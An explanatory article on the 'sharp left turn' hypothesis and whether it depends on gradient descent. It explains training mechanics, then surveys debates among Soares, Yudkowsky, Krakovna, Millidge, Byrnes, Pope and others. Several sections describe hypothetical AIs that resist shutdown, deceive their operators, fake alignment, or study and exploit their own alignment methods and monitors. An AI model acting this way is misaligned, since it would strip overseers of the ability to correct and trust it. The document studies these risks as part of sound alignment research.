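# The sharp left turn hypothesis and whether AI capability gains depend on gradient descent

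## What is gradient descent, and how else can an AI system become more capable?

The sharp left turn hypothesis is the prediction that an advanced AI system's capabilities (what it can accomplish) will at some point generalize far beyond its training, while its alignment (how far it aims at what its developers intend and accepts their correction) will not. Nate Soares named the prediction in 2022 in *A central AI alignment problem*. His main analogy was that humans became far more capable than other animals without coming to care about spreading their genes. Critics and defenders disagree about whether the prediction depends on gradient descent, the method developers use to train almost all of today's neural networks, or would hold for any sufficiently general intelligence, however it acquired its abilities.

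### Weights, loss and one step of training

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Its input is a text or an image encoded as numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums, and the last layer produces numbers that represent an answer. The same network can translate French or produce gibberish, depending only on its weights. Programmers usually start with random weights instead of choosing them by hand. *An introduction to Neural Networks for Physicists* (de Miranda, de Lima and Farias, 2025) explains that training is essentially the repeated updating of those values. Ordinary use after training doesn't change the weights, so everyone who queries a given version of a finished model is using the same ones.

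Updating requires a score. The loss is a number that measures how far the network's output lies from the wanted output, and lower is better. The gradient lists, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Gradient descent moves the weights the other way:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small positive number that sets the size of the step.

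A model with a single weight, w, might predict a taxi fare as w times the distance. Suppose a ride of 2 kilometres cost 6 euros and w starts at 1. The model predicts 2 euros, which is 4 too low, so the loss, measured as the squared error, is 16. The gradient is 2 × distance × (prediction − fare), or 2 × 2 × (2 − 6) = −16. It is negative, so raising w lowers the loss. With a learning rate of 0.05, the new weight is 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8. The model now predicts 3.60 euros, and the loss falls to 5.76. Another step brings w to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07, and later steps bring w closer to 3, where the prediction is exact. If the learning rate is too high, the loss grows instead. At 0.5, the first step would move w to 9, the prediction to 18 euros and the loss to 144, and each further step would move w farther from 3.

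A real network goes through the same cycle with all its weights at once. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) divides the cycle into three steps: run the network forward to get a prediction and its loss, work backwards through the layers to get the gradient, then update the weights. The backward pass, known as backpropagation, applies the chain rule from calculus. Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2016), in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, credit backpropagation with making deep networks trainable. They also point out that finding the best possible weights for these networks is intractable. Practitioners settle for the approximate solutions that gradient steps reach.

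The word "stochastic" in stochastic gradient descent (SGD) refers to random sampling. Suppose the taxi data also include a 1-kilometre ride that cost 2 euros. At w = 1, the gradient for that short ride is 2 × 1 × (1 − 2) = −2, and the average over both rides is −9. Plain gradient descent uses the average and moves w to 1.45. SGD picks one ride at random, so it moves w to either 1.8 or 1.1. These two results average 1.45, so SGD tends to move w in the right direction over time, although each step is noisy. Even at 2.8, the best single weight for the two rides, the long ride gives a gradient of −1.6 and the short ride +1.6, so w keeps fluctuating around 2.8 unless the developer lowers the learning rate.

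Developers accept the noise because sampling saves a lot of computation. *Stochastic and Minibatch Gradient Descent*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of ResNet-50, an image classifier. Training it on 1.28 million pictures in random batches of 256 takes 450,000 updates. Using the full set of pictures for each of those updates would take 5,000 times as much computation. The statisticians Robbins and Monro developed the underlying method in 1951, and most neural networks are now trained with some stochastic version of gradient descent, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning.

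Gradient descent has many variants. Adam, a popular one, smooths the gradient over recent steps and gives each weight its own step size. But all the standard optimizers repeatedly compute the gradient of the loss and step in the opposite direction, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Landscapes and Gradient Descent* notes. The term gradient descent therefore covers Adam and its relatives as well as textbook SGD.

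### Pretraining, fine-tuning and feedback

A large language model goes through several rounds of such updates. In pretraining, the model reads a huge body of text and predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so it is about 2.3 if that probability was 10% and about 0.7 if it was 50%. Fine-tuning applies the same rule to a smaller, chosen set of texts, such as well-written answers to questions.

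Reinforcement learning from human feedback also uses gradient descent, even though a person's opinion of an answer has no gradient. First, people compare pairs of answers, and a separate network, the reward model, learns by gradient descent to predict which answer they prefer. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and gradient updates raise the probability of the answers that scored well and lower that of the rest. For mathematics or programming, an automatic checker can supply the score instead. This later phase of training, called post-training, accounts for a growing share of recent progress, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of an international expert report.

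Most alignment training also uses gradient descent. To teach a model to refuse dangerous requests or admit uncertainty, developers choose examples or scores that favour this behaviour and run gradient updates on them. The update rule is the same whether the model is learning chemistry or honesty. Some safeguards don't change the weights, such as a filter that blocks a model's output. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers who combine safeguards in training with others at deployment and in monitoring afterwards.

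### Inside and outside the training distribution

Low loss on the training examples does not prove that a system has learned. As an extreme case, Bottou and colleagues describe a program that stores every training example with its correct label and guesses on everything else. It makes no errors in training but is useless on a new document. A useful system has to generalize, which means performing well on cases it has not seen.

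How well a system generalizes to new cases depends on how far those cases are from its training distribution, the range of situations it was trained on. Developers routinely hold back some examples as a test, but these usually come from the same range as the rest. A good test score therefore shows that the system can handle new cases of a familiar kind, but shows much less about unfamiliar kinds. Soares's prediction is about unfamiliar kinds. He expects an AI to master fields such as physics and bioengineering, probably without explicit training for its most skilled feats.

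*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses a thought experiment to show how an agent could keep its skills in a new environment but pursue an unintended goal. The agent is trained in mazes where it earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door, and every door happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards in these mazes, so the agent's scores cannot show which goal it has learned. If the agent is then placed in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, it may head for a blue door or, just as skilfully, for a red object, and the training data does not determine which. The thought experiment does not provide an estimate of how often agents would pursue the unintended goal.

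### Outer optimizer and inner learner

In that example, gradient descent is the outer optimizer, a process that builds a system from outside by changing it according to how well it performs. That system may be an inner learner, which can itself learn or search.

Natural selection and the brain are the standard illustration. Natural selection acts on genes over many generations and favours whatever increases inclusive genetic fitness, an organism's success in passing on its genes, including through relatives. It produced brains, which learn within a single lifetime. A child picks up a language in a few years while its genes stay the same. Hubinger and colleagues write that most organisms, such as plants, merely carry out heuristics that evolution has selected in advance. Humans also pursue goals by planning, so they can do things without precedent in evolutionary history, such as building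 computers.

An inner learner need not aim at what the outer optimizer selects for. Few people try to maximize the number of copies of their genes, and some decide to have no children. Hubinger and colleagues offer the comparison with evolution as an evocative analogy and do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny. How much of it applies to AI is one of the main points in dispute.

Hubinger and colleagues use slightly narrower terms. They call the outer process the base optimizer, and *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, names gradient descent as a common example. A "mesa-optimizer" is a trained model that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the model. A bottle cap doesn't qualify, because the designer did the searching to find a shape that would keep water in the bottle. Hubinger and colleagues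 think image classifiers are generally like the cap. An inner learner in the broader sense only needs to improve from experience, with or without an explicit objective. Networks can learn to do some of this. Hubinger and colleagues cite experiments in which recurrent networks, which carry an internal memory from one step to the next, learned their own optimization procedures.

Once training stops, the loss no longer affects the network, and its behaviour depends on its weights and its input. If the network is an inner learner, it can keep improving at a task without further training.

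### Five routes to greater capability

Gradient descent is thus only one of the ways in which an AI system can come to accomplish more. There are at least five:

1. Developers can run more gradient updates, for example by fine-tuning a language model on solved programming problems.
2. They can adjust the same weights by some other method, such as an evolution strategy, which makes random changes to the weights and shifts them towards the changes that scored best.
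3. The system can learn from its context (the material in its current input), from notes or from a stored memory while its weights stay fixed, as when a coding agent records which repair worked on Monday and looks it up on Tuesday.
4. A search procedure can try out different prompts or different code for the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and repeated attempts; it might test fifty versions of an agent's instructions on a set of known bugs and keep the version that fixes the most.
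5. People or machines can write symbolic programs, which compute by explicit rules that a reader can check step by step, as in the early text classifiers that Bottou and colleagues describe, where experts spelled out which word sequences marked a document as political.

The taxi model shows how similar routes 1 and 2 are. Without any calculus, one can try w = 0.9 and w = 1.1 on the 2-kilometre ride, find losses of 17.64 and 14.44, and keep 1.1. This moves the weight in the same direction as gradient descent would, and the choice is still based on a measured error. Trying both values takes almost no computation with a single weight, but a network has billions of weights and as many directions to try.

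The other three routes depart further from ordinary training. An agent's notes change the network's input. A search over scaffolds changes the software around the network, and a symbolic program may contain no network.

So "not SGD" can mean very different things. Someone who predicts that the decisive gains in AI will not come from SGD may mean only that developers will use a different gradient method, which they already do. They could also mean a network whose weights come from evolutionary search, a gradient-trained model that keeps learning after its weights are frozen, an automated engineer that rewrites its own tools, or a theorem prover with no weights to train. A claim that holds for one of these may not hold for another, particularly if it is about alignment, because an alignment method that relies on gradient updates to a network's weights can't be applied to a system without weights.

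In practice, these routes overlap. Today's note-taking agents and scaffolds mostly run on a model trained by gradient descent, so an agent's skill at using its notes comes largely from that training. Developers can also train gains from search into the weights by fine-tuning the model on the best solutions an agent found, after which it may produce similar solutions without the search. A symbolic proof checker can also be used in training. A language model writes proofs, the checker accepts or rejects them, and the results become the reward for another round of gradient updates.

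## What do proponents claim, and why would alignment fail to keep up?

The hypothesis came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California that works on the risks of advanced AI. In June 2022 its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, published *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can master most fields of human knowledge, will kill everyone. He concludes in one item that capabilities generalize further than alignment "once capabilities start to generalize far". Later that month his colleague Soares made this claim central to his post on the sharp left turn.

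Yudkowsky and Soares do not demand perfect alignment. Yudkowsky would accept an AGI that carried out a feat of superhuman engineering with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. They also do not call the problem unsolvable. Yudkowsky thinks a textbook from a hundred years in the future would probably let people build an aligned superintelligence in six months, and Soares compares alignment to scientific fields people have mastered. But they doubt that anyone will solve it in time, because researchers would have to succeed on the first dangerously capable system they run.

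### The OpenMind story

Soares illustrates the prediction with a fictional company called OpenMind, which trains AI systems in video games and other simulated environments. The systems learn to pursue an objective that their operators describe in English. OpenMind also teaches them several restraints, and its staff conclude from the results that alignment was easy. A system learns to let certain characters remove it from a game, so that people will be able to shut it down. It learns not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, so that it will keep its side effects small. It also practises moral dilemmas until it answers them as well as any other kind of question.

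Then one system takes the sharp left turn and starts to work well in fields far from its training. OpenMind had trained it not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely, and this lesson carries over because wishful thinking hurts performance in physics as well as in Minecraft. The shutdown training fails, and the system starts to avoid shutdown and deceives its operators when that is useful. It may still answer the moral dilemmas correctly, because a system can know what people approve of without aiming for it.

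Soares has in mind the kind of general intelligence that humans have and chimpanzees lack, rather than recursive self-improvement, in which an AI redesigns itself to be smarter and then repeats the process. He accepts that recursive self-improvement could cause a sharp left turn, but he points out that humans are far more capable than other animals without being able to redesign their own minds.

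To show what success would require, he borrows a test from Yudkowsky. An AI has to put two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate and then do nothing else. Copying a strawberry that exactly takes great capability. If the AI makes the strawberries, its developers have successfully directed it, and if it then stops, it is also corrigible, meaning that it accepts limits and correction. OpenMind has tested for direction and corrigibility only in systems too weak to copy a strawberry.

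### From better reasoning to broken restraints

The argument begins with the claim that learners correct their mistakes because, in Yudkowsky's phrase, "reality hits back". An engineer who is wrong about the strength of steel will see a bridge sag. When a neural network has a false belief, it makes bad predictions, its loss rises, and a gradient update reduces the error. A faulty way of forming beliefs is corrected too, because it leads to bad predictions on many subjects.

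Soares expects very different kinds of training to teach the same general lessons about accurate and useful thinking, because reality obeys the same logic everywhere. He compares these lessons to the laws of arithmetic, which hold for anything one counts. In this view, good reasoning is an attractor, a state that a process reaches from many starting points. Yudkowsky writes of a relatively simple "core" behind general intelligence. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a shorter restatement of the case, gives the human brain as its example, since people do astrophysics even though evolution never selected their brains for it.

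The attractor leaves one thing open, which Soares calls a free parameter: what the system is trying to achieve. A standard formula for rational choice shows what he means. An ideal agent picks the action with the highest value of

Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

where P is the probability of each outcome if the agent takes that action, U is how much the agent values the outcome, and Σ means adding up over all outcomes. Observation corrects P. If the agent thinks a bridge will hold and it falls, P was wrong. No observation can show in the same way that U is wrong. A navigation program uses the same map and the same search to find a hospital or a casino, and a better map doesn't make it prefer the hospital. Real networks may have no separate parts for P and U, so the formula only illustrates the argument.

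Developers correct a model's behaviour by scoring its answers, but Yudkowsky argues that the scores cover only a limited range of cases. Scoring doesn't correct a goal that does well on those cases and goes wrong elsewhere, as with the agent that learned to head for red things when every door was red. The scores are also unreliable, because human raters make systematic errors and an AI can get a high score by deceiving a rater as well as by doing what the rater wanted. A reader commenting on Ramana Kumar's 2022 post *Will capabilities generalise more* made a similar point, that human approval is easy to use as a feedback signal but fails once a system optimizes hard for it.

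So far, the argument shows only that training may leave a system with the wrong goal. The last step is meant to explain why restraints that work at first would later fail. Whatever its goal, a system will usually achieve it better if it keeps running. This gives the system an instrumental incentive to avoid shutdown, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake.

Suppose an AI values finishing a task at 1, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off first. It can expect 0.9 if it leaves the off switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch. Training might give it an aversion to disabling the switch that counts as −0.2. Disabling the switch is then worth only 0.8, so the AI will leave it alone in every test with tasks of this size. But the same aversion is too weak on a task that the AI values at 10, because it can then expect 9 if it leaves the switch alone and 9.8 if it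 disables it.

Yudkowsky also expects alignment to fail if developers make the aversion grow with the stakes or make the rule absolute. He compares this to training a system on arithmetic and then teaching it that, as a special case, 222 + 222 = 555. The exception might hold on familiar problems, but he thinks it would very probably break on new ones, because it conflicts with everything else the system has learned. He adds that MIRI tried and failed to write a coherent formula for an agent that lets people shut it down but doesn't try to cause the shutdown. One group's failure is evidence that the problem is hard, but it doesn't show that no solution exists.

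The arithmetic comparison depends on the assumption that an AI which reasons well about the world will also pursue its goals coherently, and the first commenter under Soares's post asked why the two should arrive together. An AI might become a superb scientist long before it starts to protect itself from shutdown. As a parallel, the commenter noted that matter and energy are equivalent, but anyone who predicted before the industrial revolution that abundant energy would soon let people create matter in huge quantities would have been badly wrong. Soares does not answer this objection in the post. If scientific skill comes much earlier than coherent pursuit of goals, people could get a lot of help from AI before the instrumental incentives mattered.

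### Why testing might not reveal the problem

Yudkowsky argues that developers can't rely on finding the failure in tests and training it away, because nobody can safely let an AI attempt something lethal, watch whether people die, and give it a bad score if they do. Alignment training has to take place in safe conditions and then work in dangerous ones. Greater intelligence also changes the conditions, because a smarter system has options that a weaker one never considered. For example, an AI's behavior when it has no realistic chance of escaping human control doesn't show how it would behave if it had one.

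Some failures would appear only late in a system's development. For example, a system can't deliberately act more aligned than it is until it understands a good deal about its developers. Yudkowsky guesses that about half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will first appear after this kind of deception does. He also thinks fast capability gains are likely and could break many of the assumptions behind earlier safety methods at about the same time.

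Soares admits that this makes his view awkward to test. If a language model answers moral questions as well as it answers other questions, he doesn't count that as evidence against his view. He writes that chimpanzees follow human cues more easily than squirrels do, but that this is no reason to think more intelligent chimpanzees would be more likely than more intelligent squirrels to give up their hunger drive and eat only to spread their genes. He expects systems to improve on various measures of alignment before the turn, giving people a false sense of security.

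He says that a technical understanding of intelligence could undermine his model, as could AI systems that passed certain thresholds of capability without a sharp left turn. He names no thresholds, though, and only hopes that he would recognize them. A full superintelligence without a turn would convince him, but too late to affect his work. These are weak commitments for such a strong prediction. Critics have since made the same complaint about Soares and Yudkowsky. *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, from 80,000 Hours, lists a critique of their later book called "Unfalsifiable stories of doom".

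OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports early negative results for training a model on documents chosen to make it more aligned. The documents changed the model's behaviour on tests that resembled the training. On more realistic chat and agent tests, a model trained on aligned documents scored about the same as one trained on misaligned documents. The effect of the aligned documents therefore weakened on tests less like the training, as Soares would expect, but so did the effect of the misaligned documents. The experiment involved no leap in capability, so it tells us little about what would happen during one.

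### Which parts of the hypothesis are essential?

Soares's post combines several predictions. *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1* (Krakovna, Varma and colleagues, 2022) separates them into three main claims and two optional ones. In a later comment, Krakovna compared these claims with a broader "consensus" account of how AI could cause a catastrophe and concluded that the sharp left turn is a special case of it.

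| Claim | What it predicts | Does the sharp left turn need it? | Does the broader account need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An AI performs well in many new domains without tuning for each of them | Yes | Yes |
| 1a | Its capabilities in different domains generalize at the same time | Optional | No |
| 1b | They generalize in a sudden jump | Optional | No |
| 2 | Alignment techniques that used to work fail during the transition | Yes | Probably, in a weaker form |
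| 3 | People can't prevent the transition or align the system in time | Yes | Yes |

Claim 1 sets a high standard because it allows no tuning for the new domain. Even people often fall short of it. For example, someone who has learned to gather insects needs more practice before hunting large game. On a looser reading, an AI could get some practice in each new field, as long as it needed no special help from its developers.

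A sudden jump in capability is possible even if an AI's skills improve gradually. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that one missing skill could be holding back many others. For example, an AI might know a lot about computers and people but not understand that it is an AI in training. Once it understood this, it could use what it already knew to plan around its training, and it would become much more capable without learning anything else.

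For claim 3, they describe two ways people could fail. People might not notice the transition, because it is too fast or they aren't paying attention. Or they might notice it and still make too little progress on alignment. The second failure could happen over years, so evidence that AI progress is gradual counts against claim 1b but not against the rest of the hypothesis.

Krakovna departs most from Soares on Claim 2. In its strong form, the claim is that developers need a fundamentally different kind of alignment technique for the more capable system. She thinks the broader risk requires only a weaker version, in which existing techniques fail in some way. For instance, a method for inspecting a model's internal workings might miss deceptive reasoning without being the wrong kind of method. Refuting the sharp left turn would therefore not show that advanced AI is safe.

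### Is it easier to judge an outcome than to bring it about?

In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2024) argues the opposite of the central claim. He started from a conjecture in a paper on training language models with human feedback that the reward model, which judges answers, usually generalizes better than the model that writes them. If judging is the easier skill, a system should be able to tell good outcomes from bad ones even when they are well beyond what it can bring about.

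Millidge's technical evidence is that reward models work well even though developers put little effort into them, and a reward model is often just a small network, or even a single layer, on top of a large model. He also finds that language models are not obviously worse than humans at judging whether an action is ethical. He thinks this makes sense because people constantly write about their values, so a model that learns to predict text learns about values with almost no extra effort.

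He finds the same gap in people and in mathematics, where checking a proof tends to be much easier than finding one. Young children know what they want and notice when they don't get it, even in new situations, long before they are good at getting it. Adults, too, are far better at criticizing outcomes than at producing them, and can object to a man-made plague, for example, without knowing how to make one.

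Millidge also argues that an AI that is unsure whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad and avoid it. Pessimism doesn't help an AI work out how to achieve something, because it has to explore and then act in just the right way. Caution works only if the AI recognizes that it is unsure. A system that has learned the wrong goal with full confidence, like the one that heads for red objects, will pursue that goal anyway.

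These arguments make it likely that an advanced AI would understand human values. Soares never predicted otherwise, and OpenMind's system gives good answers to moral questions before its turn. The dispute is over whether that understanding will govern what the system does. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a post on Soares's side, states that the main obstacle isn't AIs being confused about what their supervisors want. Training favours simple solutions, which helps smart behaviour generalise, but the post argues that this helps aligned behaviour much less.

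Reward models better support Millidge on this point, because developers do use them to shape behaviour. But he concedes that if the language model optimizes directly and without constraint against a much less powerful reward model, it may find bad answers that score well. He also says he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in the parts of an agent that act from learned habit rather than explicit planning.

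A plan is harder to check than a proof. A checker can go through a proof line by line because all of it is on the page, but a plan has its effects in the world, and Yudkowsky argues that people cannot work out all the consequences of a plan from an AI that knows more than they do. People are good at judging an outcome that is accurately described to them, but much worse at judging a proposed action when they can't foresee the outcome or when the AI describing it has a reason to mislead them.

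### Supervision and autonomy

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, tries to explain in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025) why each side finds its own claim obvious. He thinks the two sides picture different amounts of human supervision. If people check the AI's work at almost every step, they can use the advantage that Millidge describes. When the AI finds a new option, its supervisors say whether they like it. If the AI is unsure, it can ask them.

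Byrnes thinks that changes once an AI can make open-ended discoveries without people. He says this requires the AI to generate new ideas, select those that make sense, and keep building on them. The process works in any field because the AI can check its ideas against facts and logic. But each discovery also gives the AI new options and new ways of thinking. Its alignment training may not have prepared it for these, and there is no equivalent of a failed experiment to show it that it has started to value the wrong thing.

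An AI that runs a chemical company might at first bring every important decision to its owners. If it then invents thousands of new compounds and ways to sell them, the owners can't form a considered opinion on each. They have to rely on its motives, which training shaped before any of these options existed. Byrnes doubts that the advantage Millidge describes would last in this case.

Byrnes expects developers to build AIs that do without human supervisors, though keeping supervisors involved is possible in principle. He notes that an AI can't run a company unless it can keep figuring out new things in new fields. In January 2025, he thought that publicly available models didn't have the full loop to any significant degree, because they didn't select ideas in a way that accumulated. He uses "sharp left turn" to mean the change from systems without this open-ended learning to systems with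 it. He would bet that the change will take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years.

A commenter answered that gradual progress would help, because if each new model is only a little more capable than the last, developers can see what went wrong and fix it before the next one. Byrnes replied that experience with models from before the transition can't establish how models will behave after it. His reply is strong if open-ended learning is a new kind of ability. But if it comes in degrees, developers would get some experience with weak versions of it, and much of the commenter's argument would still hold.

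Byrnes is less certain than Soares that the motives would fail. He thinks an AI might apply its ability to make discoveries only to the technical problem people gave it, and keep its original motives. He calls this "neither fine-by-default nor doomed" and says he would need to know how the AI had acquired the ability. He also sees some hope that developers could engineer an AI's motives explicitly, but he leans towards pessimism because those motives would have to survive an unlimited series of discoveries.

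### The claim since 2022

Soares and Yudkowsky returned to the argument in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Much of the reasoning is the same as in Soares's 2022 post, though the book's title refers to the outcome of building superintelligence and the post is about a moment on the way there. When the host of the podcast *Clearer Thinking* asked Soares why helpful chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude shouldn't give people hope, he answered with the book's analogy between AI training and human evolution, which was also central to his post.

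The title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* leaves out an important condition. *Book Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which largely agrees with the book, states the thesis as a claim about superintelligence built under roughly present conditions and with roughly current techniques. The reviewer would also add "probably" before "dies". Yudkowsky had already limited his claim in 2022 to the techniques that people actually have, so the condition is not a retreat from his earlier position.

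MIRI published an online supplement that answers common questions about each chapter. *Lawfare*'s reviewer mentioned the extensive online resources and found the book's prose persuasive, but still judged its central thesis unproven. The review lists three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. The sharp left turn is an answer to the first question. That answer depends heavily on the third, because a long period with AIs that already make discoveries on their own would give developers the experience that Soares and Yudkowsky expect them to lack.

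## Does the hypothesis assume that capability comes from gradient descent?

Soares never mentions gradient descent in his 2022 post on the sharp left turn. He writes about training in general, and the fictional OpenMind could be using almost any method. In the Alignment Forum's later reference entry, *Sharp Left Turn*, the turn happens "as an AI trains". But another later definition, in the explainer *What is the "sharp left turn"?*, requires only that capabilities quickly generalize outside the training distribution, which could also happen after training.

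If the sudden gains have to come through gradient updates, developers have a good deal of control over them, because they decide when to run the updates, can save a copy of the model at any point, and can stop. They have less control over an agent that improves by taking notes or rewriting its own tools while it works. Whether the hypothesis assumes gradient descent also affects which evidence is relevant, because most experiments on how AI systems generalize use gradient-trained networks.

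### Pope's "inner thing" and Max H's objection

The dispute began in April 2023, when the AI researcher Quintin Pope published *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. Pope describes the view he rejects as an analogy in which evolution built human brains, which then gained abilities far faster than evolution could add them. In his account, proponents expect stochastic gradient descent (SGD) to similarly create "some 'inner thing' which is not SGD" and which will gain capabilities much faster than SGD can add them to the AI. Pope thinks the analogy fails because the human leap happened for reasons specific to evolution.

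A reader who posts as Max H objected that this was not Soares's argument. He pointed out that Soares doesn't mention gradient descent, and he thought the mistake undermined Pope's case. He expected the most capable AI systems of the near future to gain many abilities by methods unlike SGD, long before any sharp left turn.

Max H's example was Auto-GPT, an open-source program that runs a language model in a loop to work through a task in many steps. Developers had trained the models inside it with SGD and human feedback, but programmers could improve the software around those models without further training. The project had hundreds of open issues and pull requests (proposed changes to the code), and people were working through them. He suggested that a future version of Auto-GPT might start to do this work itself.

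Pope replied that Soares was clearly referring to gradient descent, the way developers currently train AI, even if he didn't use the term. Some of OpenMind's training lessons still hold after the turn and others fail, which Pope took to mean that gradient training had at least partly instilled the dangerous behaviour.

But he called that point a nitpick and mainly replied that his post was about gains from outside SGD. An Auto-GPT that repairs its own code fits his description, because SGD created its ability to write software, which then improves the system faster than SGD could. He doesn't expect this to cause a sharp left turn. At the least, he thinks human evolution gives no reason to expect one, because the human leap depended on a sudden release of roughly a billion times more optimization power.

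This answers the Auto-GPT example. Pope's definition had included systems that SGD builds and that then improve by other means.

Max H then clarified that he was accusing Pope of attacking a weaker argument than Soares's, not of ignoring gains from outside SGD. In his reading, the sharp left turn is about a level of capability, roughly human and above, regardless of which method gets an AI there or how much optimization power the method uses. A human-level AI can by definition reflect on itself, deceive people and have insights that no person has had before, and he thinks these abilities are the reason to expect a sharp change. He doubted that Pope could describe the argument in a way its supporters would accept.

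Soares's post supports both readings. His phrase "general enough to be dangerous" describes a level of ability. But when he answers people who doubt that one AI could pull far ahead of the rest, he cites evolution, writing that natural selection produced a species whose arrival put a sharp kink in the curves for airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. Pope is therefore criticizing part of Soares's case, though not all of it.

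### Is human-level ability a special threshold?

In the comments under *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, another reader suggested why a threshold might exist. Above a certain level of understanding, an AI could choose what to study, recognize good sources and build new insights on old ones, which would make everything it had already read much more useful. The reader thought that if copies of himself at age 12 spent 1,000 subjective years reading the whole internet, they would probably produce little of value. He thought copies of himself at 19 might also fail, but would have some chance of producing something extremely useful.

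This would allow a large jump without any change in the training method, because a modest improvement, from gradient updates or anything else, could carry an AI over the threshold. Another commenter doubted that scientific understanding was the key, because moderately intelligent people who understand scientific reasoning already use it well, and much cleverer people still outperform them in fields such as pure mathematics. The reader who proposed the threshold also wasn't sure what it implied for an AI's values. Such a threshold supports the claim that capabilities generalize far, but the claim that alignment fails needs a separate argument.

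One of Max H's critics denied that human-level ability is special. In this critic's view, developers get AGI by training a sufficiently flexible network on data that covers enough useful behaviour. The AGI's aims would come mostly from that data, so developers who don't want it to try to escape should not train it on data that teaches it to escape.

This reply depends on gradient training much more than Soares's argument does. If an AI's abilities and inclinations both come from its training data, developers can learn a lot about the AI by studying the data. But suppose the AI reads papers on computer security after training and works out an attack that nobody has described. Its abilities now go beyond the data, and the critic would have to show that its inclinations don't also go beyond it.

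### The disagreement in the contest thread

That September, Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on AI risk, awarded Pope's post one of two $50,000 first prizes in a contest for essays that might change its views about AI. Schukraft (2023) explained in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges had 135 submissions and did not endorse every argument in the winning ones. They were looking for the best challenges to their own view, so the prize doesn't show whether they agreed with Max H's objection.

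In a comment under the announcement, Max H said that Pope had a decent argument about the systems that current training methods produce. But he thought these systems were nowhere near human level in the relevant sense, and that Pope could not simply assume that trends from weaker systems would continue past that level. Pope found this confusing and replied that his post considers two ways AI might gain capabilities suddenly, neither of them directly through SGD, and argues that developers could keep both under control.

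Pope describes two scenarios, one in which AI systems do research that makes AI more capable and one in which they repeatedly improve their own training data. He calls these fast takeoffs, meaning that capability rises too quickly for people to respond, but he reserves the name "sharp left turn" for cases in which alignment also falls behind. The second scenario still relies on gradient updates, because better data makes a model more capable only once someone trains a model on it. An Auto-GPT that improves its own software can become more capable without that training.

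Max H answered that even a small and fairly gradual gain could be enough at human level. An AI might spend a few hours reading about neuroscience, psychology and computer security, gain a few key insights, and then be able to deceive its developers. It could also study the methods they used to align it, including any bugs in the code. Pope argues that current alignment methods will not badly interfere with one another, but Max H thought this missed the danger of a system that can reason about those methods.

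By this point, both accepted that rapid gains could come from outside SGD, but they disagreed about whether alignment would survive them. Max H's position is hard to test with weak systems because he gives their good behaviour little weight. But when he said that current methods were nowhere near human level, he was describing the models of September 2023. As gradient-trained models reach human ability in more fields, their behaviour becomes better evidence by his own standard.

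### Where Soares expects the gains to come from

Soares wrote directly about gradient descent in July 2022, nine months before Pope's post. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, he discusses other researchers' proposals through imaginary conversations. He warns that he has probably misunderstood some of them, so the conversations are better evidence of his own views than of theirs.

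In one proposal, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), developers would train a second system alongside the main AI to report what the main AI knows, including whether it is thinking about deceiving them. A third system would use these reports to bring out the bad behaviour during training, so that gradient updates could remove it. Proponents hope that if gradient descent can build an intelligent system, it can also build something that reads that system's thoughts.

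Soares's first objection is that the AI's recent gains "might not have come from gradient descent". He compares this to human technology, which accumulated in culture rather than in genes. In that case, developers might not be able to correct the AI by exposing its bad behaviour to gradients, at least not easily or quickly.

He also expects the reporting system to lose track of what the AI is thinking. He imagines researchers who scan the brains of mammals throughout their evolution and learn to decode what the animals see. Then one species invents language and abstract mathematics, and the researchers' tools can't decode its thoughts about topology. If the reporting system becomes capable enough to keep up with the AI, developers face the original problem again, because they have to make sure that the system keeps reporting honestly.

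In the other passage, Soares responds to an argument he attributes to the researcher Vivek Hebbar. Soares thinks that an AI gets far more information about how to achieve things than about what to aim for. Hebbar replies that every gradient update contains some of both. If developers had a perfect measure of how good an action's consequences were, they could keep training until the system was both capable and aligned. Soares answers that this assumes all of the system's cognitive gains come from training, and writes, "I expect many of the cognitive gains to come from elsewhere".

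Suppose an AI learns 1,000 skills in training while developers score how good the results are, so each skill comes with a lesson about what to use it for. The AI then teaches itself 9,000 more by reading and experimenting, with nobody scoring the results. Hebbar's argument applies to the first 1,000. The other 9,000 will be safe only if those lessons generalize to them, which Soares doubts.

Soares's wording is strongest when he criticizes the plans. He says that ELK seems to assume that most gains come from "the slow grind of gradient descent", and that Hebbar's reply assumes the hard problem away. But his own alternative is also an expectation. In these passages, he supports it by comparing AI with human culture, and he doesn't say what mechanism would produce an AI's gains. He hasn't shown that he is right, but if he is, a plan that depends on gradient updates has a serious gap.

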